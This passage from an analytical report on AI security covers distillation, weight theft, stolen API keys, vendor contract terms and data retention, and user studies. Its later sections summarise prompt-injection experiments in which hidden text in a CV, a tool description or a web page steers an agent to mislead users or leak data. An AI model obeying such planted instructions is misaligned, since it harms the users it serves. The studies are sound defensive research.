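Distillers can also avoid the vendor's interface by buying saved conversations from proxy services and other resellers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. Bans cannot recover conversations that have already been saved. Hiding the model's reasoning does help, because resellers cannot sell the full reasoning if they never saw it.

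Contract terms give vendors limited protection. *How to catch a distilled model*, a 2026 LessWrong post, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, but that no specific law prohibited distillation at the time. The terms entitle a vendor to close an account, but they are much less useful against a foreign company that opened the account under a false name or bought the conversations from someone else.

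### How well the accusations hold up

DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages, which might include text written by other AI systems. This denial covers only R1, not the campaigns that Anthropic dates to 2026. China's government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, but that warning does not address whether the copying took place.

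Anthropic says it is highly confident that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled its models. In February it reported tracing DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matching Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The evidence is plausible, but outsiders cannot inspect the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because these companies compete with it and because it cites distillation as a reason to keep American limits on chip exports.

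Three government agencies back the accusations in the September advisory, which names six companies, but parts of it are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but then the dates are wrong. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, although OpenAI had released its weights for anyone to download and adapt.

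These errors don't overturn the main finding, because Anthropic's account of the signature trick is specific and OpenAI and Google have complained of similar behaviour. It is much harder to tell how much distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. The agencies call it the core of these companies' development strategy, but the number of exchanges isn't enough to establish that. We would also need to know how the same models would have performed without the copied data.

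### Keeping the weights

Distillers collect their material over weeks, which gives the vendor time to respond. A thief who gets the weights out has finished the job, so the protection has to work beforehand. RAND, in its 2024 work on securing weights, sorted defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who make a moderate effort or are not after one target in particular.
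- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders.
- Level 4 stops most routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations.
- Level 5 stops most of the operations to which those organisations give top priority.

RAND thought that the top level would need help from governments' own security agencies.

The large vendors have written their own security commitments, which they can change, and tied them to how dangerous a model could be. Anthropic adopted a stricter security standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard was meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale, recommending level 2 for some dangerous abilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework also required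 stronger security at higher levels of capability, but did not use RAND's levels.

One way Anthropic protects its model weights is by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that such a limit can greatly slow a theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection that carries 125 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. A limit of one megabyte a second would stretch that to more than eleven days, giving somebody a fair chance of noticing. Customers would hardly notice the limit because ordinary answers are short text. This control is much more specific to AI than most measures that protect a company's files, and it remains useful when the model changes.

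Few losses of model weights have been publicly confirmed, and the best-known ones began with people who had permission to hold the files, so stronger defenses against outside intruders would not have prevented them. Meta gave its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in early 2023, and within days somebody had posted the files publicly. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral acknowledged that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of one of its models. The intrusion at Fireworks, in which the intruder reached some customers' unfinished weights, was closer to the kind of theft that RAND had in mind.

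### Stolen keys and resold access

LLMjacking begins with a search for keys. The September threat report describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. A thief, or a reseller who buys the stolen keys, then sets up a proxy. Customers pay a reduced price to send requests to the proxy, which forwards them to the vendor with a stolen key and returns the answers.

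The theft of an AI key can harm its owner and others in ways beyond the bill. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That activity would at first have appeared in the vendor's records as the key owner's.

This trade now supplies a wider group of attackers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November that AI had made attacks faster and cheaper. The centre attributed this largely to easily available hacking software, combined with either capable open models or "illegal API resellers". It added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. Closing down the resellers would help only partly, since attackers could turn to open models, which need no key. Earlier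 that month, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) also described hackers stealing AI access tokens for LLMjacking.

Account holders can make a stolen key less useful by restricting where it works, how soon it expires, and which models it can use, such as only the cheap model the application needs. A spending cap stops all use once the account reaches a set amount, while a spending alert only sends a message. Many cloud "budgets" only send alerts unless the customer sets up something more.

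Greig reports charges of $100,000 a day, or about $4,200 an hour. At that rate, if an alert goes out at $1,000 late in the evening and nobody reads it for eight hours, the thief will have spent about $34,000. A $1,000 cap would limit the loss to about that amount, but it would also shut down the company's own chatbot for the night. A sensible arrangement is a cap well above normal use, an alert far below the cap, and a separate key for each application, so that one theft doesn't shut them all down.

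### Who asks for these protections

Vendors have needed little outside pressure to fight distillation, much as Anderson and Moore's argument would predict. Anthropic promised countermeasures in February and reported large effects in October. Its customers lose little when a competitor copies Claude, and may gain if the copy is cheaper. But the defences do inconvenience them somewhat, through identity checks, hidden reasoning and occasional false alarms.

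The interests of vendors and customers can conflict more directly. In discussing biological research, Anthropic's threat report argues that a vendor must retain at least some data to spot misuse, and mentions users who abuse zero data retention to avoid scrutiny. A bank that asks for zero data retention is protecting its clients, but the vendor would lose records that could reveal model theft.

Vendors have a strong incentive to protect model weights, but it doesn't reflect the harm a thief could do to others with the model. A vendor that considers only its own loss will probably not pay for the very expensive defences needed against a determined state. Customers are unlikely to demand those defences either, since their service would continue as normal after the theft. Pressure for them would therefore have to come from governments, and from staff and outside researchers who worry about misuse.

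LLMjacking costs vendors little, so it has given them the weakest reason to act. Distillation may be changing this, because the proxy services that supply distillers also use stolen keys. A vendor that wants to protect its model now has its own reason to notice when someone else starts using a customer's key.

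## What business customers ask for in contracts

Vendors protect their models without much prompting, but customers usually have to ask for more protection for their own data. The best time to ask is before signing, because staff soon come to depend on the product and switching becomes expensive. The protections customers get range from a setting that changes what the vendor stores to a promise of an email after a breach.

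### From questionnaire to signature

Only 15% of UK businesses review the risks posed by their immediate suppliers, so many purchases involve no security review. A large, careful buyer reviews a vendor in several stages. Suppose an insurer with 4,000 employees wants an AI assistant to summarise claims files. Its security team first sends the vendor a questionnaire, often a standard one with hundreds of questions on matters such as how quickly the vendor patches its servers and which suppliers will hold the data. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a standard questionnaire for AI systems.

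A vendor that answers "no" on a security questionnaire is not obliged to do anything about it. But if ten large prospects ask about the same missing control, the sales staff will press the engineers to add it, and existing customers will probably benefit too. The questionnaire's weakness is that the vendor fills it in, so a vendor with a poor injection filter can truthfully tick the box for having one.

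Vendors also answer many questions in advance on a "trust centre", a website with certificates, audit reports and prepared statements. OpenAI and Anthropic both run one. Trust centres save both sides time, but customers may read what the vendor chose to include instead of asking their own questions.

The insurer's engineers then run a trial and decide what the assistant may read and do. This changes the insurer's systems more than the vendor's but is probably the most useful stage for limiting prompt injection, because the insurer can refuse to let the assistant send email.

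Participants in a February 2026 roundtable at the law firm Loeb observed that a contract for an AI product can run to three or four linked documents, and that the product may contain another company's model with its own terms. Their IT departments doubted that AI companies could keep customers' data separate or obey limits on its use. Those doubts are reasonable, because signing a contract doesn't change the vendor's systems. If the contract limits storage to seven days, an engineer still has to change the setting on the customer's account. If nobody does, the customer may find out only after a breach.

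### The main terms

Vendors publish the standard terms that most customers accept. Anthropic's are in its *Commercial Terms of Service* and *Data Processing Addendum*. OpenAI has a similar addendum (OpenAI, 2025), which supplements its services agreement and has been in force since January 2026. OpenAI (2023) sets out what the company requires of its own suppliers when they handle data. *The AI Vendor Contract Is Becoming More Important Than the Privacy Policy* (2026), by the law firm Tucker Ellis, is a checklist of terms for customers to negotiate. The table uses the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for training and liability.

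| Term | Anthropic to customers | OpenAI to customers | OpenAI's demands on suppliers | Tucker Ellis's advice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the data | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the customer explicitly agrees | Supplier may use data only as OpenAI instructs | Forbid it without explicit consent |
| Notice of a breach | Within 48 hours | "Without undue delay" | Within 48 hours | Within 24 to 48 hours |
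| New suppliers | Advance notice; 15 days to object | Notice; 30 days to object | 30 days' advance notice; OpenAI may object for any reason | Advance disclosure and a right of approval |
| Audits | Normally once a year at most, at the customer's expense | Once a year at most, at the customer's expense; a report summary may replace it | If the law requires it or OpenAI suspects a breach; supplier helps at no extra cost | A right to independent assessments |
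| Limit on liability | Last 12 months' fees | Last 12 months' payments, with exceptions | Not in the addendum | Exempt data breaches from the limit |

The ban on training addresses a risk specific to AI, that a model trained on one customer's text might repeat it to another. The ban does not limit how long the vendor stores the text. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) applied the ban to content from "paid Services". The current version drops the word "paid", which makes the promise slightly broader, but it is unclear from the wording whether any customer asked for the change.

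A 48-hour deadline for breach notices starts when the company giving notice learns of the breach. Suppose a customer's data passes to a vendor, then to a supplier, then to the supplier's cloud host. If the cloud host is breached, each company could meet a 48-hour deadline and the customer might not hear until the sixth day. The notice may also contain little detail, since a message that an investigation is under way, like the one Mixpanel sent OpenAI, may be enough to meet the deadline.

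The definitions matter as much as the deadlines. Both vendors' notice clauses cover only personal data, so a customer that lost source code but no personal data would have to rely on the general confidentiality terms, which set no deadline. OpenAI's definition of a breach explicitly includes data held by its suppliers. Anthropic's refers to a breach of "Anthropic's security", so it is less clear whether a break-in at a supplier counts, although Anthropic accepts some liability for what its suppliers do.

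A customer's right to object to a new supplier is fairly weak. An Anthropic customer who stays silent for 15 days is treated as consenting, and if the customer objects, Anthropic promises to seek a solution in good faith. OpenAI's customers can end the affected service and recover prepaid fees if the two sides don't agree, but when OpenAI is the buyer, it chooses the remedy itself.

Liability caps weaken a vendor's incentive to prevent breaches, because they limit how much of a customer's loss the vendor has to pay. If the cap is twelve months' fees, a customer that pays $5,000 a month could recover at most $60,000. If a breach exposes 50,000 people's records, and notifying them and monitoring their credit costs $5 a person, the total is $250,000. The customer would bear at least $190,000 of that, even if the contract let it claim these costs. But the vendor could owe $60 million if the same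 breach affected 1,000 customers of this size, so it still has an incentive to prevent one.

OpenAI lets customers claim for indirect losses if it breaks its security commitments, but the overall cap on liability still applies unless there was gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a claim covered by an indemnity. Tucker Ellis advises customers to exempt data breaches from the cap altogether. Vendors have reason to refuse, because one breach could then cost them far more than the customer paid.

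The security measures in these contracts are almost all ordinary. Anthropic commits to passwords of at least 16 characters, encryption, restricted staff access and a yearly penetration test, in which outside experts try to break in. OpenAI also promises encryption and limits access to staff who need it. Neither Anthropic's schedule of measures nor Tucker Ellis's checklist mentions prompt injection. A lawyer could follow all of the firm's advice and still leave the insurer with an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a claimant's letter.

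### What the certificates cover

Customers that can't inspect a vendor themselves usually rely on an outside audit, such as a SOC 2 report, which gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For example, to check that former employees lose access, the auditor might pick 25 people who left and find out when the company closed each account.

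The company describes its own system and chooses which subjects to include besides security. OpenAI's latest Type 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and deals with security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It leaves out the remaining optional subject, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The period includes the Mixpanel breach, which shows how little a report can guarantee but doesn't discredit this one, because a company can follow its procedures and still lose data through a supplier.

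ISO 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI. A certifier checks that the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, and reviewed its own performance. The check can lead a company to make lasting changes, such as requiring a named manager to approve each new use of AI. ISO 27001, an older standard, sets similar requirements for information security in general. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists ISO 27001 among the company's certifications.

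Neither SOC 2 nor ISO 42001 sets a maximum success rate for prompt injection. A vendor could record the risk from hostile emails, accept it and keep its certificate. The certificate would also remain valid after a model upgrade that made the vendor's filters less effective. Customers would get more useful evidence by asking for the results of recent test attacks on the product, in the configuration they will use, with new tests after every major upgrade.

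### How much a breach exposes

Retention is the contract term that most directly affects how much data a breach exposes. If the insurer's staff send 10,000 prompts a day and the vendor stores each for 30 days, a thief who copies the store once gets 300,000 prompts. With seven-day storage, the thief gets 70,000. With zero data retention, only the prompts being processed at that moment are exposed. If each takes ten seconds and staff spread their work evenly over eight hours, that is about three or four prompts.

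Shorter storage helps proportionally less the longer an intruder stays. In ten days, staff send another 100,000 prompts, so the total exposed rises to 400,000 with 30-day storage and 170,000 with seven-day storage. Even with zero data retention, an intruder who can read live traffic could see up to 100,000 prompts in that time. Zero data retention also would not have protected the stored copies stolen through Fireworks.

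Zero-retention arrangements also have exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and offers zero retention only for certain products. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs on its developer platform for up to 30 days, according to company documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Customers who want zero retention need OpenAI's prior approval and become responsible for ensuring their users follow its policies.

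A vendor that stores less data has less material for detecting abuse. Suppose an attacker sends one harmless-looking request a day for 20 days, and only the full sequence reveals a plan to break into a company. A vendor that stores requests for 30 days can examine all 20 together, but one that stores them for seven days can see only seven at a time. With zero retention, the vendor normally has to judge each request separately.

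Zero data retention can also hurt the customers who ask for it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is hard to spot without monitoring traffic. An insurer that insists on zero retention would have less data exposed in a breach, but its vendor may be slower to notice someone using the insurer's stolen key.

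### Samsung and the first business chatbots

In March 2023 Samsung's semiconductor division began letting staff use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, Korean media reported that employees had pasted in confidential source code twice and the transcript of an internal meeting once. This sent the material to OpenAI, though nobody has shown that another user saw it. Samsung first limited the length of prompts, and by early May it had banned generative AI tools on company devices.

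On 28 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which excluded customers' chats from training by default. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) have the same date. OpenAI had already stopped training on data from its developer interface by default on 1 March, before Samsung's leak. It announced its plan for a business subscription on 25 April, a week before news of Samsung's ban. The timing therefore doesn't support the simple explanation that Samsung's leak led to the product.

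Samsung's leak may still have contributed, along with other pressures. JPMorgan Chase had restricted ChatGPT in February, and Italy's data protection authority had blocked it at the end of March. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to sell to companies that would not buy the consumer version. It was most likely responding to worried employers in general, of which Samsung was the best known.

The promise not to train on customer data became a lasting part of the ordinary business product. OpenAI's later *Business Terms* extended it to ChatGPT Team, a plan for smaller groups. But the business product did not prevent a mistake like Samsung's. An engineer can paste secret code into a business chatbot just as easily, and the contract only limits what the vendor does with the code afterwards.

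### An order to keep deleted chats

A lawsuit later showed how promising to delete data differs from never storing it. In May 2025, a US court hearing a case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. According to Dataconomy, the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, but not Enterprise customers or those with zero-retention agreements. The requirement to save new chats ended that September.

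A small firm on the Team plan had OpenAI's promise not to train on its chats, but could not make OpenAI delete them on schedule. OpenAI had not broken its contract, since vendors' deletion clauses normally make an exception for legal duties. Zero-retention customers were better protected because OpenAI had no stored chats to preserve. OpenAI did store Enterprise customers' chats, but it did not have to preserve them because the court excluded those customers.

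The order shows that zero retention can protect customers from a risk that probably few of them had considered when they signed. OpenAI already offered the option before the order, so we can't infer from the order whether customer demand created it. Sales of zero-retention agreements may have risen afterwards, but OpenAI has published no figures that would show this.

### Customers against 30-day storage

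A dispute in 2026 is much better evidence that customers can change a product. In June Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to detect misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic explained that the rule changed nothing for most organisations, but those with zero data retention would have to give it up to use the new models.

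Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August, OpenAI committed in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, citing customers' need for predictability.

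About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributed the move to companies' difficulty using the models with sensitive information. The title overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models released in November, still lists 30-day storage as the default.

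Anthropic and OpenAI have designs that change who holds the stored text. Under Anthropic's design, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer's staff, without review by Anthropic employees. OpenAI's design also lets customers hold the text, or have OpenAI store it under keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI receives a limited signal indicating the type of suspected misuse, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

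Customer demand probably started Anthropic's project, even though OpenAI's announcement came first. A wire report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd on 20 August cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic had been working on the change for months with more than 100 customers. A system that involves three major cloud companies would also be hard to design in two weeks. OpenAI's announcement may have sped up the project, or led Anthropic to offer eligible customers temporary zero retention while they waited.

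This is stronger evidence than the Samsung case because Anthropic had a safety reason for its rule and still redesigned the system when customers objected. The customers were unusually powerful, and included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system and a quarter of the hundred largest American companies. In its testimonial, Wells Fargo describes the design as "exactly what we asked for". Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* rightly calls these customers a self-selected group of large buyers, so their wishes may differ from the wider market's.

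It is less certain that the data will be safer. A bank may guard its logs better than an AI vendor would, and a thief who broke into the vendor's storage would no longer find every customer's chats together. But Anthropic's systems still need a way to read the logs, and an intruder with a supplier's credentials got into Uber's own storage. In November Anthropic still described the system as a phased rollout and reserved the right to withdraw the temporary arrangement.

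### One practitioner's remark

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, offer evidence that seems to point the other way. They interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in their main business, partly to see how ready industry was for the EU's AI Act. They report that one company's customers had become more interested in security, although its model and security systems had not changed.

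This remark appears to come from one participant. It ends a passage about three people who thought existing security measures were adequate for at least part of their AI, and it seems to come from the third. Two of the three had non-technical jobs. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional networks, so even if more of them had said the same, that would not be a reliable estimate for the industry. The remark doesn't necessarily describe a failure, since this person saw little cyber risk to begin with.

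Ten of the 15 participants spoke of needing "blind faith" that other companies were complying with the rules. One said that even visiting a data centre and examining its systems would not settle whether it was secure, so the participant's company could not give its own clients a firm assurance. Two doubted that ISO 27001 was sufficient for AI, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. These numbers are small, but the responses fit the doubts that American lawyers expressed at Loeb's roundtable.

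### Why small customers get standard terms

A vendor would have less reason to negotiate with the letting agency from earlier than with the insurer, because the agency might pay only $3,000 a year. If negotiating one special clause took 20 hours of lawyers' time at $400 an hour, it would cost $8,000, more than two years' revenue from the agency. The vendor would then have to remember that clause, along with thousands of others, during every incident. The vendor is therefore sensible to refuse to negotiate, even when the request is reasonable.

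The agency may not notice that it has made a contract, because Anthropic's terms take effect when a customer accepts them online or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. Anthropic can change the terms by posting a new version, which takes effect 30 days later. A customer who dislikes the change can leave, but a small firm is unlikely to read the vendor's legal pages every month.

A company in a stronger bargaining position can get stricter terms, as OpenAI does from its suppliers. It requires them to report a breach within 48 hours but promises its own customers notice "without undue delay." Part of the difference may be because OpenAI drafted both documents. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) dates from June, before the Mixpanel breach, so it can't show whether OpenAI has since raised its supplier requirements as it promised.

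Small customers benefit when a large customer's demand becomes standard. The agency, for example, gets the ban on training without asking. It gains less from options that require approval or skilled staff. At 10,000 prompts a day and 20 kilobytes per prompt, 30 days of logs would take up about six gigabytes, which costs well under a dollar a month to store in the cloud. But the agency has only its clerk, and employing someone who can manage the encryption keys and investigate the warnings would cost far more than the storage.

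Small firms could bargain together, much as the banks did through the Analysis and Resilience Center, an industry group whose members helped define Anthropic's design. For example, a trade association for letting agents could agree on a few requirements and recommend only vendors that met them. This would give vendors a reason to change their defaults, and small customers need changed defaults more than additional options.

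### Insurers' exclusions and conditions

Exclusions and conditions in a business's insurance policy can both give it a reason to demand more security from vendors. An exclusion leaves the business to pay for a loss itself, while a condition requires it to take some precaution before the insurer will pay.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion that removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI, for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. A business with such an exclusion might ask its vendor to accept the risk instead, but the vendor may cap its liability at one year's fees.

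These exclusions matter less for data leaks than they appear to, because general liability policies often exclude data breaches anyway and businesses buy separate cyber insurance for them. Some cyber insurers have explicitly included AI in their cover. In 2024, for example, Coalition added wording to confirm that its policies covered security failures caused by AI. A customer therefore has to read each policy, and can't assume that an "AI exclusion" means it has no cover for a stolen chat log.

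Insurance conditions have more power to change practice, because a business that ignores them may lose its coverage. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The case gave other businesses good reason to check the answers they had given their insurers.

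Insurers are only beginning to set similar conditions for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a security standard and independent testing. This combination is promising because the insurer loses money if the tests miss something important. But insurers set prices from past claims, and they don't yet have many years of claims involving hijacked agents. Until they do, they will probably keep asking about multi-factor authentication, which helps against stolen passwords but doesn't stop a malicious email from hijacking an agent.

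### Governments as buyers

Governments can demand terms that most companies can't. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to write AI contracts that bar vendors from using non-public government data to train publicly or commercially available models without the agency's explicit consent. But vendors were already offering businesses much the same promise, so the rule probably spread an existing practice more than it created a new one.

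OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate terms for federal buyers. Under OpenAI's federal terms, later policy changes bind an agency only if it accepts them, whereas Anthropic's ordinary customers have 30 days to accept a change or leave. Agencies get different terms partly because of their bargaining power and partly because federal law prevents them from agreeing to some common commercial clauses, such as an open-ended promise to cover a vendor's losses. A vendor that wants their business therefore has to rewrite its contract.

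In December 2025, Congress directed the Department of Defense to develop security requirements for its AI contractors, covering risks such as theft and model tampering. This is one of the few purchasing rules aimed at AI-specific weaknesses. Its effect will depend on whether the department tests the systems or accepts forms completed by contractors.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese models with downloadable weights from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record, a security news site, reported that their examples of American companies using such models included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years.

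The proposal is not yet a rule, and it would be a blunt way to improve security. Running a Chinese model on an American company's computers does not by itself send any data to China. The model could contain hidden behaviour that its developer put there, or be easier to fool than its rivals, and a ban would remove those risks. But the ban would not require the replacement to resist prompt injection any better. It might help most by making contractors find out which models their suppliers use.

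## What the public understands about AI security risks

Consumers can't send a vendor a security questionnaire or negotiate its liability cap, so their main way to press for better security is to switch to another product. Most chatbot users could switch, but few can see the security risks that would give them a reason to.

### What regular users do and know

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) is based on a survey that screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. After the researchers removed people who rushed or failed a quality check, 906 regular users remained. Of these, 601 used chatbots at work and 763 in their free time, and many did both.

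| Reported behaviour | At work | In free time |
|---|---|---|
| Shared content they had not created | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Connected the chatbot to other programs | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Did both | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Shared sensitive information | 22% | 24% |
| Never removed sensitive details | 18.8% | 25.8% |

People who did both of the first two things were the most exposed to indirect prompt injection, because a stranger's text could reach a model with access to their calendar or mailbox. In their free time, 63 of the 906 users (7%) did both. If the sample is representative, that is about 2.5% of all UK adults, or well over a million people. Most of the files they shared were probably harmless, so these figures measure exposure, not the number of attacks.

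Users were more careful with obvious secrets. More than 92% of those who used chatbots at work said they had never entered a password, bank account number or passport number.

Of the 834 people who answered the question, 231 (28%) had tried at least once to get round a chatbot's refusal. That is about two-thirds of those who had ever met a refusal. They were about equally likely to be seeking entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits, or looking for specific information. One was writing a book and wanted a gory scene. This is mostly harmless at home, but a curious employee could do real damage with a chatbot that has access to the payroll.

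Only 36% of regular users knew that vendors could use their inputs to train models, and 14% knew that they could opt out. Because so few know about the opt-out, it puts very little pressure on vendors.

The survey is more than two years old. Vendors have since built assistants into email and office software, so the share of people with connected chatbots is probably higher now. People may also know more or less about training and opt-outs than they did then. The answers are self-reported, and Grosse and Ebert point out that people may not realise when they are sharing something sensitive, for example when they ask for advice about their depression.

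### General worry and specific harms

People can worry a lot about AI without knowing of any particular attack. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked users about the risks of system prompts written by developers. Many participants mentioned bias or hidden company agendas. One thought companies might "manipulate the AI to give answers that would benefit the companies."

This fear is reasonable, but it concerns the vendor. In a prompt injection, an outsider writes the instructions, so someone who distrusts only the vendor has no particular reason to be careful with a stranger's PDF. Some participants saw no risk because the AI "understands the prompts quite well", but attackers rely on that ability. The survey covered only system prompts, so it doesn't show how many participants had heard of prompt injection.

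Grosse and Ebert offer some evidence that general worry doesn't lead people to guard against injection. They asked how concerned people were about security and privacy, both in general and with chatbots, and neither answer predicted whether someone shared content from elsewhere. One of the two did help predict who regularly removed sensitive details from their inputs at work. Worried people may protect themselves against a harm they already understand, such as giving away a client's name, but overlook the risk that a document contains hostile instructions. This reading is tentative because the study found few reliable predictors of any behaviour and its two measures of concern overlapped.

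### Noticing that an agent has turned

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an attacker has turned their AI agent against them. They gave 303 participants realistic jobs to do with an agent's help, in a simulated workspace with CVs, code and a working email program. Each participant did three of nine jobs, and every job contained an attack. In one job, the participant chose between applicants while an invisible layer in one CV told the agent to exaggerate that candidate's qualifications. In another, the description of a taxi-booking tool told the agent to add $10 to a competitor's fare. In a third, the agent copied a mention of recent heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking.

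The researchers didn't tell participants that they were studying security. Afterwards they asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. They counted "yes" or "unsure" as noticing a risk, but to be counted as correctly identifying the attack, participants also had to describe how it worked. Among people who were shown only a one-time disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed a risk and 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Only 24% had noticed the disclaimer.

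The paper's conclusion applies the 2.7% figure to users in general, but that figure covers only the disclaimer group. It may also be a share of jobs rather than people. Elsewhere the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, which would make sense if each person had three chances to notice one.

The standard for identifying an attack was also demanding. One hidden instruction made the agent write "Universität" for "University" in a cover letter, and a participant who corrected the spelling would have undone the damage without identifying the attack. But the inflated taxi fare was much harder to check, and few people would check it in real life either. Even if the true identification rate is several times 2.7%, most attacks of this kind would succeed without the user knowing, which is a serious problem for any defence that depends on user approval.

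Stronger warnings helped somewhat, as 20% noticed something with a reminder beside every answer and 25% did with an alert that interrupted the job. The alerts apparently raised correct identification to 17.2%, although the paper labels that figure inconsistently. Because the attacks were planted, the experiment could easily show alerts when the agent's output was suspicious. A real product would have to detect an attack before showing an alert, and if it could do that reliably, it could block the attack instead.

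Another, more awkward effect of the stronger warnings was that participants who saw them but noticed no attack often trusted agents more afterward. One IT professional said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

### Did experts do worse?

Li and colleagues report that people with advanced IT or coding expertise did worse than other participants. In the disclaimer group, 6.8% of the experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the rest, and none of the experts noticed the attack in one coding job. The experts also did worse with both stronger warnings. The researchers think experts focused on the quality of the agent's work and didn't question how it worked.

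That explanation is plausible, but the gap is small. With the paper's group sizes of 69 and 114, it would be roughly five people against eleven, which could easily arise by chance. These were also experts in computing generally, so the result is weak evidence about people who study attacks on AI for a living. The finding on education is firmer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, compared with 10.7% for those with less education, a statistically significant difference.

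About three-quarters of participants felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed attacks about as often as everyone else. Those who noticed attacks had started with less trust in AI and were more likely to have had a bad experience with it.

Seeing an attack also made people's worries more specific. About half had mentioned general "privacy risks" beforehand, and afterwards some described data leaking as an agent passed it between tools. More than 90% of those who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future, but the study didn't follow up to check whether they were.

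### Still willing to delegate

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, looked at whether attacks make people less willing to hand their tasks to an agent. They gave 39 Americans an invented identity and asked them to complete six tasks, such as looking up a flight, on copies of real websites. Each page contained a trap, such as a request for a credit score that the task didn't need or a privacy policy with malicious instructions buried in it. Participants rated how willing they were to delegate such tasks to an AI agent before and after doing them.

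Participants' willingness did not change significantly after any of the six kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues caution that participants may not have been fully aware of the attacks, which would explain why they didn't lose trust. The other results support this, since all but one participant accepted the malicious privacy policy and about three-quarters typed in sensitive information that the task didn't call for.

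The result is also not good evidence of blind faith in agents, because the participants did the tasks themselves and never watched an agent fall into the same traps. Someone who spotted a trick would have learned that the website was dishonest, and might sensibly have concluded that a careful agent would handle it better. The study had only 39 participants, so it could have missed a moderate change. Participants also had less reason to be careful than they would with their own data, because they risked nothing by giving away an invented person's credit score.

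### What people do after a breach

Data leaks are easier to see than injections because companies often have to tell the people affected. The work covered here includes no comparable studies of chatbot users after a leak, so the best evidence comes from other services.

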